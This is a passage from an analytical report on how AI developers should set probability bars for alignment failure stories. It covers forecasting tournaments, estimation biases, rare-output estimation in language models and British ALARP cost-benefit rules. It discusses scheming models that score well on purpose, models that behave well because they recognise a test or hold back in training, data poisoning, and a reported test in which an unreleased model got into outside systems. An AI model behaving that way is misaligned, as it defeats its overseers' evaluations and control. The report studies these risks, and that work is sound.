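Training can unintentionally favour bad models, though. A human simulator scores better than the honest reporter whenever the labellers make mistakes, so it could be very rare among all possible networks and still be what training usually finds. Counting possible networks therefore doesn't show how often training produces a bad model, which is the frequency that matters.

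Developers can also raise the risk by how they select models. Suppose each model has a 0.1% chance of being a schemer, and developers train ten and keep the one with the best score. If any schemer would get the best score because it behaves well on purpose, the chance of keeping a schemer rises to about 1%, the chance that at least one of the ten is a schemer. Another reader of the post pointed out that the industry as a whole might keep training models for years at about the same level of sophistication. If each run has a one-in-1,000 chance of producing a model that could take over, the chance of getting at least one in 1,000 runs is about 63%. A regulator deciding about all of these models may therefore reject a rate that a developer would accept for a single model.

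### Cryptography and the other reasons

Shlegeris's third reason does not depend on how likely the bad case is. The inventors of public-key cryptography looked for a way for two people to communicate privately even if an eavesdropper reads every message between them. A cryptographer can agree that this assumption is unrealistically pessimistic, since usually nobody is listening, and still work on the problem. If she finds a method that works against this eavesdropper, it also works in every milder situation. If she can't, she has learned that people need some other way to keep eavesdroppers out.

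Alignment researchers make pessimistic assumptions in the same spirit. Those who look for alignment methods that barely reduce performance want them to work even if countries and companies fail to cooperate on safety, but often don't believe that cooperation will fail. Some assume that nobody can inspect the inside of a model because they're trying to develop an alternative to inspection. This use of pessimistic assumptions is the best defence of the builder-breaker game's strictness, and it supports a worst-case standard for research. It gives a developer much less reason to reject a scheme at deployment, just as a cryptographer who can't defeat an imaginary eavesdropper doesn't conclude that every message sent so far has leaked.

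The analogy also shows how much depends on the choice of assumptions. Cryptographers let the eavesdropper read everything that is sent, but they usually assume that her computers can't solve certain mathematical problems in a reasonable time. Without that limit, public-key cryptography would be impossible. A builder needs an equivalent limit on the AI, and nobody has yet found one as precise.

Fourth, Shlegeris considers where a researcher's work does the most good. He assumes that the chance of a good outcome follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, depending on how far progress in alignment exceeds the difficulty of the problem. A small amount of extra progress then raises the chance of success, p, in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. Work that raises the chance from 50% to 52.5% would raise it from 99% to only about 99.09%. So a researcher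 should work on situations that are worse than she expects if she thinks disaster is unlikely, and better than she expects if she thinks disaster is more likely than not.

This argument supports attention to unlikely scenarios only up to a point. Suppose a researcher thinks the world is probably easy, with a 99% chance of success, but may be hard, with a 50% chance. If she multiplies each world's probability by p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success in that world, she should work on the hard world only if she thinks it is more than about 4% likely. A one-in-a-million scenario falls far below that threshold, so the argument can't justify a worst-case standard. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher who posts on LessWrong as jsteinhardt, added that the 50% world isn't always the best target. If everyone else works on that world, a newcomer may do more good in one where disaster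 is 90% likely, and the problem may be more tractable in one where disaster is only 10% likely.

Murphyjitsu, the fifth reason, is closest to the problem of the forty stories. Sometimes a good outcome requires many things to go right, and each could go wrong in some strange way. Shlegeris guesses that about 100 scenarios are as plausible as the terrorist among the labellers, and thinks it is probably worth some people's time to stamp them out. If each had a 0.1% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be 9.5%. A risk budget addresses his concern directly, but a low per-story bar does so only if it is set at 0.1% or lower. A worst-case standard would go further than he does, because it would also cover scenarios so improbable that even hundreds of them would not noticeably raise the total risk.

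The last reason, which Shlegeris credits to Ryan Greenblatt, is that people are generally too optimistic about their plans. This justifies raising estimates of failure. If developers tend to estimate the probability of failure at half its true value, a developer who wants to catch every story with a true probability of at least 1% should answer any story they estimate at 0.5% or more. The correction lowers the bar by some factor but doesn't remove it.

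Mary Phuong, who commented on a draft, suggested separating reasons to believe that things will go badly from reasons to concentrate on the cases where they do. The first, second and last reasons concern belief, so they should change the probability anyone assigns to a story. The other three concern where to put effort, and a researcher can act on them while still thinking that the scheme she is attacking will probably work.

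### Is the worst case too hard?

One commenter on the post thought that worst-case problems are often much easier to think about, since a theorist doesn't need to describe what typically happens. Steinhardt replied that this depends on the field. In machine learning, worst-case problems are usually impossible because of the no free lunch theorem. A program that has seen 1,000 labelled pictures can reliably label the next one correctly only if new pictures resemble old ones in some way. In the worst case, they don't, and every new picture has a label the program didn't choose.

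A researcher can assume the worst about only part of a problem, but then has to choose which part. Steinhardt tried this in a paper that made a few statistical assumptions and treated everything else as worst-case. The assumptions turned out to be unreasonable, and he found the method "way too brittle in practice".

He expected most worst-case assumptions to make alignment impossible too. He was more hopeful that assumptions supported by experiments would keep holding up to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking. His example was a Redwood project to make language models behave well even when an adversary chooses their inputs. He thought the techniques of the time couldn't protect a model against even a fairly restricted adversary without making it noticeably worse at its ordinary task. He still supported the project because people would learn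 from trying, as he had from a similar competition in which he failed completely.

Christiano also thought his test might well be impossible to pass, so he and Steinhardt disagree less about the odds of passing it than about how to respond to those odds. Steinhardt would rather work from what existing models do.

If Steinhardt is right about adversaries, though, checks would do little to contain a misaligned AI. The second factor in the formula above would stay close to one, so the developer could stay within a risk budget only by making misaligned models rare. The evidence that they are rare would have to come from the kind of assumptions Steinhardt trusts, about what training produces, and a deceptive model would try to make that evidence look good.

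Another commenter answered Steinhardt by changing the goal. No program can predict well in the worst case, but a program can achieve low regret, which means doing nearly as well as the best choice available in hindsight. Suppose someone uses advice from ten weather forecasters to make a yes-or-no prediction each day for 1,000 days. A standard method for weighting the advice keeps the expected number of mistakes at most 34 above the best forecaster's total, whatever the weather. If all ten forecasters are bad, the guarantee still holds, but the predictions are bad too. The commenter hoped that keeping a robot from deliberately murdering its owner might be a similarly sensible worst-case goal, but did not claim that anyone could achieve it.

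A regret guarantee of at most 34 extra mistakes is useful if each mistake loses someone an umbrella, but useless if the first one kills everybody. The personal research notes *low vs high stakes alignment* explicitly state the underlying assumption that harm on a single step is acceptable. They also consider a catastrophe that needs 100 preconditions, none of them harmful alone. A developer who counts harm only when it occurs would record none for the first 99. The notes suggest treating each precondition as a harm in itself, which would let training correct the AI before the last one, although their author isn't sure that the trick is legitimate.

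Steinhardt's second exchange was with David Dalrymple, a researcher who posts as davidad. Dalrymple thought that worst-case problems were, if anything, too easy, since trying every possibility already gives the best worst-case result. Steinhardt replied that this result is usually unacceptably bad, and developers need an acceptable one. A scheme's worst performance can't exceed its average performance, so any scheme that is acceptable in the worst case is also acceptable on average, and the worst-case requirement is harder to meet. Dalrymple agreed, adding that in machine learning meeting it is typically impossible.

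Suppose that a score of 50 is acceptable. One scheme scores 90 in 999 of every 1,000 circumstances and zero in the other. A second scheme scores 10 everywhere. The second has the better worst case, but nobody would want to use it. Both schemes fail a worst-case standard that requires a score of 50.

Dalrymple pointed to a standard between the worst case and the average, which he called quantile-case performance. A developer ignores the worst 1% of circumstances, say, and asks how the scheme does in the rest. The first scheme passes that test comfortably. Engineers who run web services routinely set such targets, for example that 99% of requests finish within a certain time. Dalrymple thought that theorists had neglected the idea, apart from work such as probably approximately correct learning, in which a program must, with at least a stated probability, keep its error rate below a stated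 level. He also listed a paper on an algorithm that certifies, for each action it proposes, a limit on how much worse than the best choice that action could be in that round. People could use the certificate to refuse an action before it did any harm, which an ordinary regret guarantee doesn't allow.

In this report's terms, a quantile standard is a risk budget. Ignoring the worst 1% of circumstances means accepting up to a 1% chance that the scheme falls short, whether that chance comes from one failure story or forty. But the standard doesn't measure how far the scheme falls short in the circumstances it ignores, so the first scheme passes whether its zero stands for a few wasted hours or human extinction.

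## Can anyone tell a one-percent story from a one-in-a-thousand story?

A per-story bar and a risk budget are both only as useful as people's estimates of how likely a failure story is. If one careful person estimates 1% and another estimates 0.1%, a developer whose bar is between those figures will have to answer the story or not, depending on whom she asks.

### Four months of argument

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Nobody can check a forecast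 about 2100 in time to pay a prize for it, so the organisers also tried paying people for predicting what the other participants would say.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Catastrophe here means an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The two groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI, where specialists put the chance of extinction at 3% and superforecasters at 0.38%.

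A 1% bar would fall between those last two figures, which, like the survey figures, cover all AI systems together. Forecasters have even less evidence about a single failure story for a scheme that nobody has used yet, and there is no reason to expect them to agree more closely on it.

Discussion hardly narrowed the gap. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, although participants could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, likewise concluded that neither side changed the other's views much.

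Some of this may come from how the tournament worked. Participants who commented on the announcement described slow written exchanges, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details in the meantime. Readers also pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. They added that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing interest in extinction risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may therefore have been unusually worried before the tournament began.

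People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. A person's estimate for AI may partly reflect how dangerous they think the world is in general, which would explain why arguments about AI changed it so little.

### What the scores showed

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, researchers report that both groups had underestimated AI. Four of the questions concerned tests of AI ability:

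| Outcome that occurred | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

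Multiplying each group's four probabilities together favours the specialists by about 65 to 1. That overstates the evidence, because the four results probably share one cause, unexpectedly fast progress in language models. The specialists also expected more progress in green technology than the superforecasters did, and there they were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50.

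The two groups were about equally accurate across all the scored questions. The researchers also found correlations close to zero between a person's score and their estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2100, so a developer can't settle the dispute by listening to whoever has forecast best so far.

The scores are also a weak test of whether people can tell small probabilities apart, because on a short list of rare events, someone who calls them all impossible will usually score well. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that then didn't happen.

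Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of failure at 1% in each of a series of independent cases, and another puts it at 0.1%. If ten cases pass without a failure, the evidence favours the second forecaster by only 1.1 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 takes about 331 cases without a failure. A single failure would be evidence of 10 to 1 for the first forecaster, but if that failure is a catastrophe, nobody may be left to compare the forecasts.

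We can learn more from forecasts of less extreme events, such as those in the institute's later survey *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, because more of those events happen. The next tournament questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual forecasters. A developer can reduce the noise in her estimates this way, but the median won't correct a mistake that most of the forecasters share.

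### The effect of wording and detail

How people are asked for a small probability can affect the answer more than who is asked. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the researchers gave people from the same sample examples of very unlikely events and asked for odds instead of percentages. One reader noted that estimates then fell by a factor of about a million.

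Commenters disagreed about why. People may associate percentages with ordinary uncertainties and odds with lotteries, or the examples may have pulled the answers down. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, said the size of the effect had surprised the researchers. They had expected it to be smaller for specialists, most of whom had already thought about the subject, and for superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. The same reader replied that even a much smaller effect could change the estimates enormously.

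Adding detail to a story can also make it seem more likely. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional forecasters at a conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The second event can't be more probable than the first, because every case of it is also a case of the first. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the simple event and 0.47% for the detailed one. The invasion gave a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to imagine.

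Each step that a breaker adds to a failure story makes it easier to believe, but is also one more condition that has to hold. A developer may therefore put a persuasive, detailed story above a 1% bar when it belongs below.

Listing sub-cases also raises people's estimates. In an experiment by Tversky and Derek Koehler, published in 1994, students put the chance that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause at 58%. When students instead gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the figures added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53%. The two itemised totals add up to 126%, when they should add up to 100%.

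The reverse happens when a list leaves something out. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. With the full diagram, people assigned 7.8% of failures to a branch for all other problems. The researchers then removed three named branches that had accounted for 39%. The share for "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8%, but people mostly failed to notice what was missing and put it at only 14%.

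People can make both mistakes with a list of failure stories. A critic who names ten people who might poison the training data makes poisoning seem more likely than a critic who mentions the danger once. This effect is separate from the arithmetic of splitting one story into several. People also give too little weight to failures that nobody has described, such as Shah's overlooked circumstance. A developer can limit the first error by estimating the probability of the whole class of stories before its parts, then keeping the parts within that total. The second error is harder to correct because she doesn't know which failures are missing.

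### When the argument itself may be wrong

When a developer argues carefully that a failure story has only a one-in-a-million chance, the chance that the argument contains a mistake can matter more than that estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) worked this out in *Probing the Improbable* for disasters such as asteroid strikes and particle collider accidents.

Let F be the failure and S the event that the argument against it is sound. The argument yields only P(F | S), the chance of failure if the reasoning holds. The full probability is

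P(F) = P(F | S) × P(S) + P(F | not S) × P(not S).

Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They suppose that the report's argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, so the overall risk is about a thousand times what the report claimed. If the catastrophe did happen, by far the most likely explanation would be a flaw in the report.

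The table applies the formula to invented failure stories.

| Claimed probability | Chance the argument is flawed | Probability of the story if it is flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| One in a million | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 30% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 30% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 1% | 30% | 5.3% |

In the first two rows, nearly all of the risk comes from the chance of a flaw, so refining the one-in-a-million figure isn't worth the effort. In the last row, the correction barely matters. The developer had dismissed the story in the fourth row under a 1% bar and now has to answer it.

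The formula also helps a developer with a moderate bar, because the overall probability can never exceed the claimed probability plus the chance that the argument is flawed. If she claims 0.1% and is right to think her argument 99.5% reliable, the total is at most 0.6%, even if the failure is certain whenever her argument is flawed. She can therefore defend a dismissal under a 1% bar without knowing P(F | not S), the hardest quantity to estimate. Under a one-in-a-million bar, she would need far more reliable reasoning, or strong evidence that the story would stay unlikely even if her argument failed.

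Serious arguments are sometimes wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get a drug dose wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4–8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

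Physicists also estimated that the risk of a collider at Brookhaven in New York creating a planet-destroying form of matter was less than two in a billion per year. Their reasoning took about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument had about a 0.3% chance of being flawed. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap. The physicists had counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but observers would find themselves on a surviving planet even in a universe where most planets perish. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the collider was apparently safe despite the flawed argument.

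Alignment research has its own cases, such as the faulty theorem behind prover-estimator debate and Christiano's atomic story, which he showed to be impossible and then repaired. Ord and colleagues note that even a claim of impossibility only sets P(F | S) to zero, so the second term, P(F | not S)P(not S), remains.

When the claimed probability of a risk is already tiny, correcting nearly any error in the argument would raise the estimate, because there is almost no room below it. Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a mistake could as easily mean the risk is lower as higher. If a critic calls a story 99% likely, doubts about the critic's argument would lower the estimate.

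A second objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that the pencil has no plausible way of doing so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to end in disaster, so the two possibilities cancel. This reply is of little use to an AI developer, because a failure story does describe a way for things to go wrong. Someone who favours a looser bar can still complain that P(F | not S) is a guess, and that a pessimist who is free to choose it could push almost any story past a low bar. The formula shows a developer that her decision depends on this guess, but she has to estimate the value some other way.

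A second argument helps if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Physicists assessing the danger of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider gave three arguments. Any such black holes should evaporate. If they don't, they should keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger. If both of those arguments fail, the survival of old, dense stars still limits how fast a black hole could grow. For an alignment scheme, two independent arguments that are each flawed 5% of the time would both be flawed 0.25% of the time, and the fourth row's 1.6% would fall to about 0.2%. The improvement would be much smaller if both arguments assumed that a model isn't holding back in training, because both would fail if that assumption were wrong.

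### Asking experts about parts of a story

Some researchers try to make estimates more reliable by breaking a story into parts. In 2025, Barrett, Murray and colleagues built nine models of cyberattacks by criminals who use AI. They divided each attack into steps and estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they strike, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Human experts made these estimates in a Delphi study, in which people answer separately, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The researchers also used language models to simulate experts. They tied the estimates to AI systems' scores on tests of hacking skill, then combined them in a simulation that carried the uncertainty through to the total.

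Estimating each step separately, rather than asking for one number, lets critics dispute one step without rejecting the whole model and lets experts update particular estimates as new test scores come in. The method also starts from attacks that criminals already carry out, so the experts mainly have to judge how AI changes a known rate. No such rate exists for deceptive models that escape their developers' control, and dividing that story into steps would leave experts guessing at each one.

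Errors can also build up across the steps. If a story has six steps and each estimate is off by a factor of two in a random direction, the product will typically be off by a factor of about five. If the experts lean the same way on every step, the product will be off by a factor of 64, which is more than enough to confuse a 1% story with a one-in-a-thousand story. The simulation can't detect a bias that the experts share.

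### Measuring instead of judging

For one kind of failure, researchers can measure the probability instead of relying on judgement. If the model already exists and the failure is a clearly defined output, they can run the model many times and count how often the failure occurs. But they learn almost nothing from 10,000 runs about an event that happens once in a billion. Wu and Hilton (2024) at ARC looked for better methods in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*.

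They used three small language models and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of code. For each combination, they chose 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model would output with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They established the true probabilities by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of input. They then limited each method to 65,536 runs, too few to expect most of these outputs to appear even once.

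One approach was importance sampling, which alters the inputs so that the rare output appears more often, then gives each appearance less weight to correct for the change. An input made 1,000 times as common counts for a thousandth as much. The other approach uses the network's internal activity. Its most successful version splits the activity on each run into two parts and treats the parts as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part then turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

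Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a program that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can search for an input that produces a particular result. Estimating how often that result appears is still easy, because the scrambled output behaves as if random. The search would also fail on a model that misbehaves only when it sees a signal its developers can't guess, which is one reason ARC remained interested in methods that use the model's internals.

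To compare the methods, Wu and Hilton used a score that depends on the ratio between the true probability p and the estimate q:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The penalty is 6.7 points for estimating 0.1% when the truth is 1%, but only 1.4 points for estimating 1% when the truth is 0.1%. Underestimating a danger tenfold is therefore penalized almost five times as heavily as overestimating it tenfold.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, showed that which method does better can depend on how estimates are scored. They added a method that estimates the chance of a rare event from a series of more common ones. For instance, if a tenth of samples pass the first of six increasingly hard thresholds, and a tenth of those that pass each threshold also pass the next, the chance of passing all six is one in a million. When the score treated over- and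 underestimates about equally, their method often beat the earlier one that recombines internal activity. When the score punished underestimates heavily, the earlier method could do better, because it tends to overestimate. A developer estimating the chance of a failure story should likewise decide whether overestimating or underestimating is worse before she picks a method.

They also objected that Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's raw estimates using the true probabilities, which someone testing a real system would not know. Without the adjustment, some methods that return zero for the rarest outputs would look less useful.

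Other researchers start from the rate of harmful answers to individual queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely a model is to misbehave on each query in a small test set, tracks how the worst cases become more extreme as the set grows, and extends that trend to the much larger number of queries the model will receive in use. The forecasts were often accurate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the arithmetic of the forty stories to calculate the chance that at least one of a model's future queries carries a risk above a chosen threshold. The researchers tested this method on 7,725 queries, consisting of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals, and used 30% of them to forecast the rest.

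Both forecasts assume that later queries resemble the tested ones. This assumption is reasonable for a chatbot answering familiar kinds of question, but it fails for a model that behaves well because it recognises a test. Many of the most serious failure stories describe such a model.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to avoid the problem by predicting a network's behaviour from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, without running it. *Competing with sampling*, by one of ARC's researchers, explains that the organisation turned in 2025 to the more concrete goal of beating random sampling. ARC reported its first clear success in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple kind of neural network. ARC's method starts with an approximate distribution for the inputs and works out, layer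 by layer, how the network would transform it.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, the best versions of its method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The gains were larger for rare events. The method sometimes came within 30% of the true probability for events 100 times rarer than sampling could detect with a similar amount of arithmetic. An estimate that close could easily separate a 1% event from a 0.1% event.

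But these networks were untrained, with random weights. Training creates structure that the current method doesn't track, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects this structure to be much harder to handle. ARC has since launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve its algorithms for random networks.

Even a perfect version would supply only part of what a per-story bar requires. It would give the chance that a particular trained model misbehaves on a specified range of inputs, and somebody would have to define the misbehaviour precisely enough for a computer to recognise it. A developer choosing a scheme before training also needs the chance that training produces such a model. Christiano notes in *Returning to ARC* that nobody can yet predict by analysing GPT-5.6 even how often it will solve a simple class of mathematics problems. They have to run it and count. ARC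 is betting that finding an explanation for what a network does is not much harder than finding the network by training, and Christiano gives that bet less than even odds. If it fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within six to twelve months.

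## How should the cost of answering a story count?

To decide whether to answer a failure story, a developer needs to know how much work the answer would take and what dangers it would create, as well as how likely the story is. A story with a one percent chance of happening deserves an answer if the fix takes an afternoon, but may not if the fix would create more danger than it removes.

### When a repair pays

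Suppose a story has probability p and an answer removes a share r of that risk. If L is the loss from the catastrophe and c is the repair cost, the answer saves p × r × L on average. It pays when

p × r × L > c,

or equivalently when

p > c / (r × L).

The right-hand side is the lowest probability at which the repair is worth making, so each repair has its own per-story bar. The bar is lower when the repair costs less or is more effective, or when the catastrophe is worse.

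The developer has to measure c and L in the same unit. She can do this by asking how much extra risk of the catastrophe would be as bad as paying for the repair. If her answer is 0.01 percentage points, then c is 0.01% of L.

If a story has a 1% probability and answering it removes half of that risk, the answer reduces risk by half a percentage point. If the answer costs the equivalent of 0.01 percentage points, the story must be at least 0.02% likely (0.01% divided by one half) to justify it. This story is fifty times as likely as that, so it is clearly worth answering.

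Now suppose the repair takes several months, and the delay gives a less careful rival a 10% chance of getting ahead. If catastrophe is 20 percentage points more likely when the rival leads, the delay adds 2 points of risk, and the bar rises to 4%. The repair removes only half a point, so the developer shouldn't make it, although the story is as likely as before. Under a fixed bar of 1%, she would have to make both repairs.

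The developer still faces a 1% risk after rejecting the costly repair. She can look for a cheaper repair or decide not to use the scheme, though whether to use it is a separate question.

The share r has to describe the effect on the total risk. In the earlier example of forty stories that share one deceptive model, completely blocking one route seems to lower the risk by half a point but lowers the total by only about 0.008 points, because the model can use another route. A repair that costs 0.01 points would then seem worthwhile but do more harm than good.

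When a repair answers many stories, the developer can add up how much it reduces the risk from each. A 2-point repair that halves the risk from forty equally likely stories is worth making once each has a probability of about 0.1%, compared with 4% if it answered only one story. If the forty stories are independent and each has a 0.5% chance, the repair lowers the chance that at least one happens from 18.2% to 9.5%, a drop of almost nine points from a 2-point repair.

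Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), counts benefits the same way. In its *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, a measure aimed at one kind of accident also gets credit for every other risk it reduces. The ten culprits together can therefore justify strict checks on the training data, even if no single one would.

### What developers pay

Computing power is the easiest cost to measure. In August 2026, OpenAI expanded the monitoring of its models' reasoning and tool use after an unreleased model got into outside systems during a test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the workloads it monitors. The article then describes this as a fifth of a whole computing cluster, which is a different quantity.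 If the monitored workloads use a quarter of the company's computing power, the monitoring adds 5% to the total.

OpenAI also lost time. It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it strengthened its safeguards, and restarted the run on August 28, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. False alarms cause smaller delays. Under the new system, staff have 30 minutes to show that a security alert is false before the flagged process stops.

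A developer can easily overstate the cost of delay. HSE lets a company count only the production it loses. Oil left in the ground while engineers work on a platform can still be extracted afterwards, so the company may count interest and extra running costs but not the value of the oil. It also has to show that it couldn't have done the work during a planned shutdown. A delayed model can still be released later too, but competitors may take some of its customers in the meantime, so the cost of the delay lies somewhere between the interest and the full revenue.

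A repair can also make a system less useful. In prover-estimator debate, the new rules reject some true claims. A monitor that wrongly blocks one honest task in twenty also reduces usefulness, even if it is free to run. Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD, 2019) counts lost defence capability as a cost when deciding how far to reduce a risk. Lost usefulness is hard to quantify because it depends on which tasks the system can no longer do and whether people have another way of doing them.

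Finally, a repair can create a new risk. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a developer who uses human feedback to stop a model from helping people build weapons. That training can make the model more sycophantic, and someone then has to decide whether to accept the new problem.

The less careful rival belongs in this last group and is the easiest cost to abuse. HSE doesn't let a company count costs that fall on other people. To object to a repair because of those costs, a company would have to show that the repair fails to reduce risk overall. British nuclear regulation has the same problem. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, by an independent taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton, found that operators must reduce only the risks they control. Slow safety work at a dockyard can make operations at sea more dangerous, yet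 nobody has a duty to keep the combined risk low.

AI developers have no such overseer either, and each can say that its rivals are worse. Suppose three developers all skip the repair for this reason. They all keep the extra half point of risk, and at least one is wrong about who is the most careful. If all three had made the repair, nobody would have gained a lead from the delay, and the 2-point increase in risk would have largely disappeared. So a developer that relies on this argument needs evidence that the repair would change who leads, and that it couldn't get the others to make the repair too.

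### The British rule

The formula treats costs and benefits equally, but British safety law favours the fix. It requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, which the Court of Appeal explained in *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949. A company weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and can refuse a measure only by showing that these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

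HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* calls it grossly disproportionate to spend £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees, but not to spend the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. In cases between these extremes, inspectors presume that the company should adopt the measure unless the company proves otherwise.

If D is the highest ratio of cost to benefit that the company must accept, the bar becomes

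p > c / (D × r × L).

HSE has no fixed value for D. As a starting point, its nuclear inspectors use factors that HSE put to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. A measure can cost up to three times its benefit for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public.

HSE's checklist uses the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340, a loss that HSE values at about £37 million in 2003 prices. The chance of an explosion is one in 100,000 per year, and the plant will run for 25 years, so p is 0.025%. Eliminating the risk is worth £9,283. If the factor is ten, the company might have to spend up to about £93,000.

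For an AI developer, a factor of ten lowers the bar for the safer repair from 0.02% to 0.002%, and for the riskier repair from 4% to 0.4%. The 1% story would then require the developer to add two points of risk to remove half a point, which would be absurd. The factor makes sense when it multiplies money, time and trouble, which are the sacrifices the court listed. The developer should subtract any risk the repair creates from its benefit before applying the factor.

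When the cost is money, there are two good reasons to favour the fix. The developer pays for the repair, while the public bears most of the loss from a catastrophe. The developer also makes the estimates, and an argument that a story is very unlikely may contain a mistake. A factor above one allows for both problems.

Fingleton's taskforce thought British nuclear regulation shows the harm such a rule can do. Operators often add a control because they expect it to take less effort than persuading the regulator it is unnecessary. When regulators assessed a Japanese reactor design, its developers added expensive air filters that cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. An inspector also proposed alternatives for the same reactor's fuel pool, some of which would have made it more dangerous. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, by contrast, challenged earthquake controls for a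 new facility and saved about £94 million and nine months.

The taskforce also found that the gross disproportion test isn't used internationally and that British judges disagree about it. In 2011, a Supreme Court judge called it an "unjustified gloss" on the law (Nail, 2025, *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*). The taskforce wanted the legal test to be what is proportionate, given the hazard, its likelihood, the number of people at risk, the measure's cost, and whether it would prevent a desirable activity.

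The UK government accepted all the taskforce's recommendations in principle. But Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* reports that ministers will define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, which suggests the phrase may survive. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reports that promised clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late by the end of September 2026.

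The nuclear examples are weaker evidence about AI than they seem. The filters were wasteful because the remaining risk was already close to zero. A story with a 1% chance of catastrophe is much riskier, so a strict rule is less likely to waste money on it. But the taskforce's warning does apply to a developer who answers dozens of far-fetched stories because she finds it easier than arguing with her critics, when her engineers could have spent that time on a more likely one.

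### If the loss has no limit

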